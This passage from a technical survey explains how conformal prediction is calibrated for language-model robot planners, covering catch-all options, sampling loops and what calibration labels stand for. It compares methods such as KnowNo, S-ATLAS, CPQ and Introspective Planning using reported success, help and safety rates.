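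A catch-all that remains beside a correct action causes a different problem, because the robot asks for help when it could have acted. Ren and colleagues print seven kitchen scenarios in which KnowNo kept a single correct action and a baseline called Simple Set kept several options. Simple Set adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a chosen level. In two of the seven scenarios, Simple Set kept the catch-all and one acceptable action. In one of these, the user wanted something to drink and any of three drinks would do. KnowNo kept only the bottled tea, whereas Simple Set kept the tea and the catch-all and would have asked for help. The seven scenarios cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because Ren and colleagues selected them from cases in which KnowNo succeeded without help.

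### Whether models choose "none of the above" when they should

The catch-all is useful only if the model gives it more confidence when the list is bad than when it is good. A model's bias towards certain answer letters can interfere with this. The KnowNo paper reports that GPT-3.5 favours D and E, while the notes to the released code report a bias towards C and D. In either case, a uniform shuffle puts the catch-all under a favoured letter in 40% of lists, so the model's confidence in it depends partly on its letter. According to the notes, adjusting the scores of particular letters did not help much because the bias varied with the context. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

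Recent tests outside robotics suggest that models are less likely to recognize that no option is correct when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes an experiment that removed every correct choice from existing questions and filled the lists either with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset or with each question's own wrong choices. When the lists included "none of the above", the models selected it in 93% to 100% of the lists of random choices. With the questions' own wrong choices, they selected it in 79% to 88% of the lists on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, but in 7% to 37% on ECtHR, which uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

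A planner's bad lists probably resemble the lists of plausible wrong choices more than the random lists, because the model generates its options from the instruction. If the user asks for the plastic bowl to be heated, the list may contain four sensible actions for the metal bowl but is unlikely to contain four actions about shoes.

When the same experiment left out "none of the above", the models' average confidence in their chosen answer was still 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on ECtHR and MetaTool, a test of choosing software tools. High confidence in one option is therefore weak evidence that the list contains a correct one.

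Results for models that answer questions about videos are worse. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none of the above" on only 24.9% of the questions where it was correct, averaged over the option's four possible positions. Random guessing would give 25%. The rate ranged from 18.2% in position A to 29.6% in position C, so moving the option did not solve the problem. Across all the models tested, "none of the above" mostly received a probability near zero, and removing the correct answer hardly lowered confidence in the chosen option.

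Such low confidences do not break a conformal planner's guarantee, but they can make the planner ask for help more often. If all 48 catch-all labels in the example have confidences near zero, the 361st score, which sets the threshold at ε = 0.10, belongs to one of them. The confidence cut-off is then also near zero, so the planner keeps almost every option and asks for help almost every time. If ε is above m, the threshold can stay among the scores of real actions, and the planner may remove the catch-all in most of the scenarios where it is right.

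The opposite error, where a model chooses the catch-all even though the list is good, could also occur and matters too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) covers the option both as the correct answer and as a wrong one. Designers of a planner need to measure both errors on lists that their own generator produces.

### Deciding separately when to add the catch-all

A planner can use a catch-all without relying on the model's confidence in it. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) introduces CPQ, a method for models that only return samples. It defines a label, "Everything Else", that stands for all outputs not yet sampled. A set that contains this label and every sampled output covers the truth by definition but is uninformative. CPQ's objective therefore puts a heavy penalty on using the label and a smaller one on large sets.

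To decide when the label is necessary, Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, the probability that the correct output is not among the samples. They use the Good–Turing estimator, a classical method whose basic form is the share of samples that occurred exactly once. A high share suggests that further sampling would probably produce new answers. If 5 of 50 sampled answers occurred once, the estimate is 0.1.

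This works best if the model produces answers with their true probabilities. Noorani and colleagues assume this to derive the optimal rule, though their coverage guarantee does not need it. But a real model can repeat the same mistakes. In an example from Azizi, Qwen3-8B was asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. It answered Antwerp in 72% of its samples and Madrid in 28%, but the reference answer is Amsterdam. With 50 samples, that is 36 answers of Antwerp and 14 of Madrid. Neither appears exactly once, so the basic Good–Turing estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing.

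Azizi compared four rules for adding a catch-all label after sampling, on 29 combinations of model and question-answering benchmark. Each question had 50 sampled answers, and the target was 90% coverage. The label counted as correct whenever no sampled answer matched the reference. The table shows averages over the 29 combinations.

| Rule for adding the label | Share of sets with the label | Share of those in which the answer was missing | Coverage, counting the label |
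|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi's learned detector | 0.459 | 0.569 | 0.924 |
| Variation among answers to the same clarified question | 0.506 | 0.481 | 0.918 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.878 | 0.371 | 0.989 |
| Calibration step from CPQ | 0.848 | 0.384 | 0.987 |

All four rules exceeded the target, although the sets contained a matching answer for only 65.2% of questions. The CPQ step added the catch-all label to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. In those combinations, the label could not distinguish good lists from bad ones, and a robot that treated it as a request for help would never act alone. Azizi fixed the number of samples, so the experiment did not test CPQ's rule for when to keep sampling.

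The learned detector is a logistic regression with 15 inputs, including the number of distinct answers, the sizes of the two largest groups of answers, several measures of uncertainty and how often the model refused. It gave a question whose answer was missing a higher score than one whose answer was present 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the Good–Turing estimate and 50% for chance. For each combination of model and benchmark, Azizi trained the detector on the others, but some of those contained the same questions answered by a different model, so it might do worse on new questions.

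Even so, the detector added the label to 45.9% of the sets. The label accounts for the difference between 0.924 and 0.652, or about 27% of questions. On about another 19%, the detector added the label even though the samples included a matching answer. A robot with a detector of this quality would ask for help in nearly half of all scenarios because of the catch-all alone, and in about two in five of those cases, its list would already include an acceptable action.

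A newer and larger model did not remove the difficulty in a small pilot. With Qwen3.5-35B and 30 test questions from each of three factual benchmarks, coverage was 0.978 counting the catch-all label and 0.689 without it. The label was in 82% of the sets. The answer was missing from 35.8% of those sets and from 31% of all sets, so the label gave almost no information about whether the answer was missing.

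Azizi recommends reporting coverage with and without the label, and how often the method adds it. For a planner, the equivalent figures are how often the set contains an acceptable action, how often only the catch-all provides coverage, and how often the robot asks for help. A 90% success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot almost always finds the right action or mostly waits for instructions.

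### Choosing from a fixed list

The alternative is to use a fixed list of actions instead of generating options. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of robots. It lists every decision a robot can make by combining the robots' skills with the known objects in a scene. In the paper's simulated homes, robots could go to a place, grab an object, put it down, open a door or remain idle, which gave 28 decisions with 12 objects. S-ATLAS queries the language model about each decision to get a confidence score, then applies a conformal threshold.

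The model cannot invent an action that the robot has no skill for. If every task is feasible with the listed decisions, the right next step is always on the list, so m is zero and the coverage ceiling is 1. Wang and colleagues assume this feasibility. They also assume that the objects and their locations are known and do not change, and that the robots execute their skills without error. The list does not ensure that an action is appropriate. All robots shared the same 28 decisions, even though some missions forbade a robot to pick up a knife.

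For comparison, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write four options for the whole team at each step, as in KnowNo, and added the choice "other option, not listed". Their results show how often generated lists fail in robot planning.

| Robots in the team | Steps with a valid generated option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 10 | 20% |

For a single robot, the missing-option rate was 5%, lower than on most of Azizi's question-answering benchmarks. That rate is per step, so if failures were independent, about 40% of ten-step plans would include at least one list with no correct option. For larger teams, each option has to specify an action for every robot, which is much harder to get right. With three robots, lengthening the list from six options to eight lowered the missing-option rate only from 52% to 48%, and it was still 48% with ten. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current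 ones would presumably do better.

### The length of a fixed list and its omissions

A complete list can be very long. If each robot has 28 possible decisions and a planner treats the robots as one system, it has to score 28² = 784 combinations at each step for two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ for 15. S-ATLAS avoids this by having the robots choose in turn, each with the earlier choices in its prompt. Two robots then need 2 × 28 = 56 scores, and 15 robots need 420.

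Long lists also lead to more requests for help. Wang and colleagues tested the two arrangements with two robots and a 90% target. With Llama-3-8B, the help rate was 8% when the robots chose in turn and 30% when the planner scored all 784 pairs. With the older Llama-2-7B, the rates were 29% and 88%. Planning took 3 to 4 minutes when the robots chose in turn and 23 to 24 minutes when the planner scored every pair. The length of the list may not explain the whole difference, since the model must also judge two robots' actions at once when it scores a pair. But Wang and colleagues observed more generally that larger sets of options tend to increase help rates.

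The list of 28 actions stays short partly because each action is a small step. Putting a bowl in a microwave takes a sequence of going, grabbing, opening and putting down, and every step has to be right. A list of complete actions like KnowNo's would be much longer. With 50 objects in a kitchen, the pattern "put this in that" alone has 50 × 49 = 2,450 versions, although most of them make no sense.

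A fixed list also omits anything its designers did not think of. The simulated homes contained a knife, bread and tomatoes, but none of the five skills cuts anything. If a user asks for sliced bread, no sequence of these skills is acceptable, so m is above zero again. Calibrating only on feasible tasks then overstates coverage, just as dropping the scenarios without an acceptable option did.

The user may not be able to fix the omission either. When S-ATLAS asks for help, the user can pick an action from the set or halt the robot, but cannot add an action. If the only decision left is to remain idle, the robot does so without asking for help. The idle option means that the robot has no useful work to do, for example because its teammates have taken all the tasks, so it cannot also be used to signal that the list is inadequate.

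Designers could add a catch-all to the fixed list, which would give infeasible requests a correct label and let the person respond. If the skills cover most requests, the catch-all would be the correct option less often than on a generated list. But the model would still have to recognise infeasible requests. When asked for sliced bread, for example, it would have to prefer the catch-all to grabbing the knife or the bread, both of which look like sensible first steps.

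## Sampling until an acceptable option is likely to be present

KnowNo has the language model generate four options whether the instruction is easy or hard. A designer could instead let the number vary, sampling one option at a time and stopping when the list probably contains an acceptable one. *Conformal Language Modeling*, by Quach, Fisch and colleagues, presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Their method calibrates the rule for when to stop sampling, whereas KnowNo calibrates a threshold for removing options from a finished list. Quach and colleagues developed the method for answers, summaries and medical reports, but it could also apply to a robot's options, since they are text too.

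### The loop and its three thresholds

The loop starts with a prompt and an empty set, and repeats four steps:

1. The language model produces a new output.
2. The software computes a quality score for the output, such as the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. If the score is below a threshold λ₂, the software discards the output and returns to step 1.
3. The software compares the output with those already in the set. If its similarity to any of them is above a threshold λ₁, the software discards it as a duplicate and returns to step 1.
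4. Otherwise the output joins the set, and the software computes a confidence score for the whole set. If this score is at least λ₃, the loop stops.

The loop also ends after a fixed number of draws, the sampling budget, and then returns whatever the set contains.

The score for the whole set can be the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set, or the sum of the quality scores. If the set holds two actions with quality scores of 0.44 and 0.41, and the stopping threshold λ₃ is 0.8, the loop stops when the set is scored by the sum (0.85) but continues when it is scored by the maximum (0.44). Designers may choose any function that does not depend on the calibration data. A poor choice makes the sets larger or wastes draws, but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

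To calibrate the three thresholds, designers run the loop on prompts whose outputs they can judge. The loss for a prompt is 1 if the returned set contains no acceptable output, and 0 otherwise. A loss of 1 can mean that the loop stopped before drawing an acceptable output, or that it drew one and discarded it.

Because the thresholds interact, the simple ranking of scores in split conformal prediction cannot be used here. That method requires that loosening a threshold only ever add to the set. Lowering λ₂ lets weaker outputs into the set, and if the set score is a sum, they make it reach λ₃ sooner. The loop may then stop before an acceptable output is generated, so loosening a threshold can raise the failure rate.

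### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a procedure that doesn't require this property. Designers list a finite set of configurations, each a choice of values for all the thresholds. They use a configuration only if they can reject, using the calibration data, the hypothesis that its true failure rate is above ε.

The test in conformal language modeling is a binomial one. If a configuration fails on F of n calibration prompts, its p-value is

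p = P( Binomial(n, ε) ≤ F ),

the probability of F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε. At a higher true rate, so few failures would be even less likely. A configuration that violates the target therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less with a probability of at most 5%.

With 400 calibration scenarios and a failure-rate limit of ε = 0.15, a configuration exactly at the limit would fail 60 times on average. To pass a test at the 5% level, a configuration can fail at most 47 times, which gives a p-value of 0.037; with 48 failures, the p-value is 0.0505.

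Testing many configurations also means that some bad ones will pass by luck. Ten values for each of three thresholds make 1,000 configurations. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated probability of a false pass, δ, by the number of tests. With δ = 0.05, a configuration passes only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which allows at most 33 failures in 400.

Fixed sequence testing is less wasteful. Designers order the configurations in advance, test each at the full level δ, and stop at the first that does not pass. A bad configuration can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Quach and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to find a promising order and another to run the tests. In their experiments, the second part held between about 1,500 and 3,100 prompts, compared with KnowNo's 400 scenarios.

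The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P( the set contains an acceptable output | calibration data ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues' stricter calibration of KnowNo has the same form, with δ = 0.01. The guarantee covers all the passing configurations at once, so designers can use the same data to pick the most efficient one. Quach and colleagues measure efficiency by giving equal weight to the size of the set and to the share of draws made after the first acceptable output.

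The proof requires independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones.

### When more samples stop helping

Suppose each draw is acceptable with probability 0.3, independently of the others. After k draws, the probability of at least one acceptable output is 1 − 0.7^k. Six draws give 0.88 and seven give 0.92, so a target of 0.9 requires seven. In general, the number of draws needed is ln(ε)/ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that a draw is acceptable and ε is the allowed probability that none is. Quach and colleagues use this formula to motivate their stopping rule, but note that nobody knows p for a real prompt.

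Now suppose that for 12% of prompts the model never produces an acceptable output, and that p is 0.3 for the rest. Coverage after k draws is 0.88 × (1 − 0.7^k).

| Draws | Coverage if p = 0.3 for every prompt | Coverage if p = 0 for 12% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.578 |
| 7 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.855 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.879 |

Drawing more options can raise the coverage ceiling only to 0.88. The missing-option rate is 19% at seven draws and would still be 12% with unlimited draws.

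Even without impossible prompts, an average success rate is a poor guide to the number of draws needed. If the success rate p is 0.5 for half of the prompts and 0.1 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but seven draws give a coverage of only 0.76, and reaching 0.9 takes 16 draws. The easy prompts rarely need the extra draws. A stopping rule that responds to the outputs can avoid the unneeded draws if the set score distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones.

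### What the sampling budget makes achievable

The sampling budget determines which error rates a user can achieve. According to Quach and colleagues, these range from the error rate of a single draw to that of the full budget. In the example with impossible prompts and a budget of 20, the range is from 0.736 down to 0.121. If the user tolerates an error rate above 0.736, the first output alone is sufficient. If the tolerance is below 0.121, no thresholds can meet it, and the method normally returns no configuration. The designers then know before deployment that they must accept more errors, raise the budget or find a better model.

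A conformal planner in the same position gives no such notice. In the earlier example, where 48 of 400 lists were unusable and ε = 0.10, the robot showed its whole list every time, and in 12% of scenarios the list still had no acceptable option. The binomial test gives those 48 failures a p-value of about 0.92, so the full list would not pass as a valid solution.

The test also protects against calibration sets that happen to include too few cases with a missing option. If the true missing-option rate is 0.15 and the designers ask for ε = 0.14, the rule based on averages returns a threshold for about 27% of calibration sets. The binomial test with δ = 0.05 would accept the full list for only about 1%.

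This protection also makes the test reject some feasible targets. At ε = 0.15, the 48 failures are slightly too many to pass at the 5% level, and a configuration that discards outputs or stops early can only fail more often. The designers would therefore get no configuration, although ranking with infinite scores gives a valid average coverage of 0.85 from the same data. *SAFER* (2025) uses a similar test to calibrate a single number of draws for all prompts, and abstains if an upper bound on the failure rate at the full budget is above the target. *MiRD* bounds the failure rate for a fixed budget only on average over future questions, so it needs less margin but has no separate confidence level δ.

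Conformal language modeling can decline a whole task by returning no configuration, but once it has a configuration, it never declines an individual prompt. If the budget runs out before the set score reaches λ₃, the loop returns the set without a warning, and any resulting failure counts towards ε. A planner could ask for help when the budget runs out, but the original method does not include this.

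### Results from 2023

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a budget of 20 and δ = 0.05, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Task | Language model | When a program accepts an output |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | 14 medical labels match those of a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Word overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 |
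| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | The answer exactly matches a reference answer |

On all three tasks, the average failure rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, scoring sets by the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as counting draws did, averaged over the achievable targets. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting draws produced sets of competitive size. Scoring each set by its highest quality score usually wasted the fewest draws.

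These models are far weaker than current ones. In two printed X-ray examples, ε was 0.7, so the guarantee covered an acceptable report for only 30% of images. A modern model could achieve much lower error levels.

Conformal language modeling can fail to find a configuration even at error levels that the sampled solutions should allow. In a later comparison, *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) ran the method with GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved about 85% of the problems within 25 draws, so an error level ε near 0.15 should have been achievable. But the method found no configuration in any trial with ε below 0.2, and found one in every trial only when ε was at least 0.25. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute this to the filters, which sometimes discard correct solutions.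 On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, the method found no configuration at any error level from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Predicting the number of draws

Shahrokhi and colleagues propose Generative Prediction Sets, a method in which the number of draws is set using only the prompt. For each calibration prompt, they record how many draws the model needed to produce its first acceptable output, or M + 1 if none of the M draws in the budget was acceptable. A separately trained predictor estimates the success probability p for each prompt, and the geometric formula converts p into a predicted number of draws. Ordinary conformal prediction then adds a correction based on how far the recorded numbers exceeded the predicted ones on the calibration prompts.

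For example, suppose the budget is 25 draws, ε is 0.1 and the correction adds four draws. If the predictor estimates p = 0.3 for a new prompt, the formula gives seven draws, and the method makes 11. If it estimates p = 0.05, the formula gives 45 draws. The correction raises this to 49, which is over the budget, so the method abstains.

With probability at least 1 − ε, the method is guaranteed either to return a set with an acceptable output or to abstain. This probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as prompts, so the guarantee has no δ. Abstaining counts as success, as covering the catch-all option does in KnowNo. The predictor determines how often the method abstains. If the predictor gives the same estimate for every prompt and too many calibration prompts have no acceptable output, the corrected estimate always exceeds the budget, so the method abstains on every prompt.

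In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the better of two predictors used the activations of a small open model, Phi-2, because GPT-4o-mini's are not public. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of trivia questions, the method returned an acceptable output for at least 45% of prompts at an error level of about 0.1. Conformal language modeling returned almost nothing at such strict levels. The predictor did worse on a set of short programming tasks, probably because it had only 150 training examples.

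Failures can still be common among the prompts that the method answers. If it returns an acceptable output for 45% of prompts, fails on the permitted 10% and abstains on the rest, it answers 55% of prompts, and 18% of those answers contain nothing acceptable. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for controlling the probability that the model is correct given that it answers, because a user can see whether it has answered. That probability would also matter to the owner of a robot that acts in only 55% of scenarios.

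### Estimating what another draw would add

The method of Noorani and colleagues, CPQ, spends a shared budget where further draws are likely to be most useful. Its catch-all label depends on the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, whereas its rule for stopping depends on how quickly the missing mass is falling. Noorani and colleagues estimate that one more draw would lower it by

2 × N₂ / t²,

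where t is the number of draws so far and N₂ is the number of different answers that have occurred exactly twice. If four answers have occurred twice in 20 draws, the estimated gain is 8/400, or 0.02. CPQ stops when the gain falls below a threshold, which designers set so that the average number of draws stays within the budget. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and the explanation agree on the version given here.)

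If ten draws produce ten different answers, the missing mass is estimated at 1 and the gain at 0. CPQ therefore stops, although almost everything may still be unseen, and relies on the catch-all label for that prompt. Stopping can be sensible because a single extra draw rarely helps when there are very many possible answers. But the estimated gain is also 0 after the first draw of any prompt, so a working system needs a minimum number of draws before applying the rule.

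CPQ guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the set contains the correct output or the catch-all label. This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, for any error level and any budget, so CPQ never rejects a task as a whole. It declines on individual prompts by including the catch-all label, and at a strict error level it may do so on nearly all of them.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, at the same average number of draws. They added the catch-all label to the other two methods so that all three could reach the targets. The table shows the share of sets that contained that label.

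| Task | Target coverage | CPQ | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising geometric shapes | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Understanding dates | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

CPQ used the label least on every task, but each test set had only 125 to 150 prompts, and the figure of 0.16 had a standard deviation of 0.14 across random splits. The other methods were also used in ways they were not originally designed for. Azizi tested CPQ's calibration step without its stopping rule, and the step used the label far more often.

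### Sampling a single answer from the high-scoring outputs

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) returns one output instead of a set. A second model rates its confidence in each claim of an output, assuming the earlier claims are true, and the product of these ratings is the output's score. The method samples only from outputs whose score is at least a calibrated threshold τ. For some prompts, no output may score that high, so the method adds an abstention response that always passes. This response is given a small weight before filtering (0.1 in the experiments).

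In practice the method draws a pool of outputs, removes those below τ, and makes a weighted random choice among the remaining outputs and the abstention response. With a pool of 20, each output has a weight of 0.9/20 = 0.045, and abstention has a weight of 0.1. If all 20 outputs pass, the probability of abstaining is 0.10. If five pass, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 5 × 0.045), or about 0.31. If none passes, the method always abstains.

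The guarantee limits the expected loss over all prompts to ε, but it counts an abstention as zero loss, so it does not limit the error rate among the answers that the method gives. The guarantee holds exactly for sampling from a finite pool of this kind. For sampling from all the outputs the model could produce, it holds only in the limit as the calibration pools grow.

In experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, the method met its targets for factual accuracy on biographies of 682 people. As the targets became stricter, the overall error rate fell because the method abstained more often, but the share of entirely factual biographies among those it gave also fell slightly. On 500 MATH problems, by contrast, the share of complete solutions with the right final answer rose among the problems it answered.

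### Requirements for a planner

A planner with such a loop would have to recognise when two outputs describe the same action. Quach and colleagues detect duplicates with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "Put plastic bowl in microwave" has a similarity of 0.80 to "put metal bowl in microwave", which is a different action, but only 0.67 to "heat the plastic bowl in the microwave", which is a rewording. Any threshold that discards the rewording would therefore also discard the metal-bowl option.

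Comparing meanings should work better. Noorani and colleagues have a language model judge whether two outputs are equivalent, and Li and colleagues group outputs that imply each other. If the software fails to merge two descriptions of the same action, the robot asks the person in the kitchen to choose between them. If it merges the options for the two bowls, only one option may remain, and the robot acts without asking. The guarantee covers this error only if the people who label the calibration data judge the specific action the robot would carry out for each group.

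The planner also needs an acceptance rule that people or programs can apply to many actions. Programming tasks come with tests and mathematics problems with answers, but most household instructions have nothing comparable. Quach and colleagues consider the judgement of real users the most reliable rule, though often an expensive one. With 20 draws for each of 400 scenarios, a person would have up to 8,000 actions to judge. At 14 seconds each, the time a KnowNo label took, this would take about 31 hours, compared with an hour and a half for 400 labels. Merging duplicates reduces the number, and for Generative Prediction Sets the person can stop at the first acceptable action in each scenario. A program needs less human labor, but it can miss a detail that matters. In one of the X-ray examples, the program accepted a report that placed scarring in the wrong lung, because its labels do not record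 the side.

Longer lists also take more of the user's time. KnowNo presents at most five choices, whereas a loop with a budget of 20 could return 20. The loop adds options until one is probably acceptable, but a planner acts alone only if a single option remains. A robot that used the loop's output directly would therefore ask for help most of the time. It could apply a second threshold to the finished list, as *SAFER* and *MiRD* do for text. The two error levels then add up, so a total of 15% might allow 5% for sampling and 10% for the threshold. But the sampling stage would then have to reach 95% coverage, which takes more draws and is impossible if the model cannot generate an acceptable action in 12% of scenarios.

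Sampling also delays the robot. With conformal language modeling, a planner has to inspect each output before deciding whether to generate another. Generative Prediction Sets fixes the number of options in advance, so a planner could request them all at once.

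## Intended, permitted or safe: what the calibration label stands for

A long enough list of options usually includes a sensible action, but the planner's guarantee applies only to the options that labellers marked as right. "Right" can mean what this user wanted, anything the instruction permits, or anything both permitted and safe. The calibration procedure is the same in each case, so robots with the same 85% coverage can behave quite differently depending on which meaning the labellers used.

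### One instruction, three labels

Suppose a metal, a plastic and a ceramic bowl are on the counter. A user who means the ceramic bowl tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The language model lists one action for each bowl and assigns a confidence of 0.45 to the metal bowl, 0.30 to the plastic one and 0.15 to the ceramic one. The other 0.10 is split between an irrelevant fourth action and the catch-all option.

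| What the label stands for | Options marked as right | Nonconformity score | Meaning of 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What this user wanted | Ceramic | 0.85 | In at least 85% of scenarios, the set contains the action the user had in mind |
| Anything the instruction permits | Metal, plastic, ceramic | 0.55 | In at least 85% of scenarios, the set contains an action that fits the words |
| Anything permitted and safe | Plastic, ceramic | 0.70 | In at least 85% of scenarios, the set contains an action that fits the words and that the labellers considered safe |

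When several options are right, these scores use the one to which the model assigns the highest confidence, but other rules are possible.

Marking more options as right can lower a scenario's score but never raise it. Designers who relabel a whole calibration set from "intended" to "permitted" will therefore usually get a stricter cut-off, smaller sets and fewer requests for help. These changes occur because the designers no longer count some of the robot's mistakes, not because the robot understands its users better.

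The next table shows which prediction sets count as covered if the user wants the ceramic bowl.

| Prediction set | Intended | Permitted | Permitted and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | no | yes | no |
| Plastic | no | yes | yes |
| Metal and ceramic | yes | yes | yes |

Under the permitted definition, a robot that heats the metal bowl without asking has succeeded. Under the intended definition it has failed, but only because the user wanted a different bowl. If the user had wanted the metal bowl, a label faithful to that intent would be the metal bowl, and heating it would count as a success.

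The set with the metal and ceramic bowls satisfies coverage under all three definitions. Coverage requires only that the set contain a right option, so the set can also include unsafe options, even when the label stands for safety.

### Where KnowNo's labels come from

Ren and colleagues define a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal. The goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, which the instruction may reveal only in part. For a home robot, they envisage users stating their true intentions while the designers collect calibration data. In the experiments, the researchers instead wrote down a distribution of possible goals and sampled from it.

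For the simulated tabletop, sample code picks a goal, such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl, and then picks a phrasing for it, which may be vague. "A few" can mean two or three, and "near" can mean any of four directions. In the kitchen, one instruction is "Put the Coke in the drawer", and the goal is equally likely to be the top or the bottom drawer, so the label depends on a random choice that the planner cannot observe. For sorting toy food, the researchers invented a person with fixed preferences about 28 items and gave the planner only ten of those preferences.

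The kitchen labels follow more than one definition. For the Coke and the drawer, the right option is the one the user intends. For "Bring me a cola", either Coke or Pepsi is right, so the label covers whatever the words permit. When the user asks for "the bowl" to go in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, only the plastic bowl is right. Ren and colleagues give two reasons for this label: in one passage they write that the user means the plastic bowl, and in another that only the plastic bowl is safe. The 85% target is an average over all seven types of instruction.

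### What a planner can achieve without asking

If the intended drawer is equally likely to be either of two, a planner that never asks will choose correctly at most half the time, however good its language model is. With g equally likely goals, the limit is 1/g, so it is 25% when "near" is equally likely to mean any of four directions. If any permitted choice counts as correct, either drawer would be right, and the robot could succeed every time without asking.

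The same reasoning shows how much help a target requires. Suppose designers calibrate on drawer requests alone and want 85% coverage. A set with both drawers always contains the right one, and a set with one drawer contains it half the time. If the robot offers both drawers in a share h of cases, coverage is

h + (1 − h)/2,

which reaches 0.85 when h is 0.70. The robot has to ask in at least 70% of cases. In the other 30% it guesses, and half of those guesses put the Coke in the wrong drawer. Ren and colleagues saw a similar need for help with a two-armed robot for which they made every instruction ambiguous. It planned correctly in 84% of scenarios and asked for help in 92%.

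Hidden goals matter less in the mixed kitchen scenarios, where only the spatially ambiguous type leaves the user's goal unclear. If each of those requests has two equally likely goals and the text makes the goal clear in all other scenarios, a perfect planner could succeed without help in 6.5/7, or about 93%, of scenarios. It could therefore meet the 85% target without asking which drawer the user wanted. PaLM-2L, the main language model in these 2023 experiments, planned correctly in 62% of scenarios without help. On these assumptions, most of its failures were errors a better planner would have avoided.

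The even split between drawers is an assumption about users. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to the top drawer and 0.15 to the bottom one, and the cut-off is 0.21. The robot then uses the top drawer without asking. That choice is right half the time under the designed distribution, but always wrong in a household that keeps its cans in the bottom drawer.

### Introspective Planning and its measures

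Designers can record both the user's intention and the full list of valid options. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, did this for a planner that has a language model reason about an instruction before scoring the options.

The method starts with a knowledge base of 400 tasks. For each task, a person supplies all the valid options, and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid. Given a new instruction, the software finds the three most similar instructions in the knowledge base and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists possible actions and explains which ones fit. In "direct prediction", the model names the valid options. In the conformal version, it gives a confidence for each option, and the planner applies a calibrated threshold. The calibration label is the option the user intended, so the guarantee has the same form as KnowNo's.

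A single word can determine whether an instruction has one right answer. In the data that Liang and colleagues describe, "Bring me that soda" refers to a particular drink, even if Coke and Pepsi both fit the words, while "Bring me a cola" allows either.

Their Safe Mobile Manipulation data extend KnowNo's kitchen with an oven, a grill and a deep fryer, and with objects such as trays, plates, clothes and electronic devices. The data contain 400 calibration scenarios and 200 test scenarios. Liang and colleagues also assembled 200 safety-critical scenarios of three types:

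- Safety settles an ambiguous instruction, as when the choice is between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave.
- Several choices remain after considering safety, as with stainless steel, plastic and ceramic bowls.
- The instruction is clear but unsafe, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

Success and help rates alone do not measure whether the robot asks a sensible question. If a user wants a soda and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot asks for help and the set can count as a success, even though it should not include the apple. Liang and colleagues therefore added six measures. The table gives their 2024 results, in percent, for GPT-4 Turbo on the 200 test scenarios. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

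| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: the set contains the intended option | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Help: the set contains more than one option | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Exact set: the set contains all the valid options and no others | 37.5 | 58.0 | 93.0 |
| Non-compliant: the set contains an option that departs from the instruction | 51.0 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
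| Unsafe contamination: the set contains a potentially unsafe option | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Over-asking: share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is uncertain | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Over-stepping: share of the robot's certain choices that are wrong | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 |
| Unsafe rate: the robot is certain of an unsafe action | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

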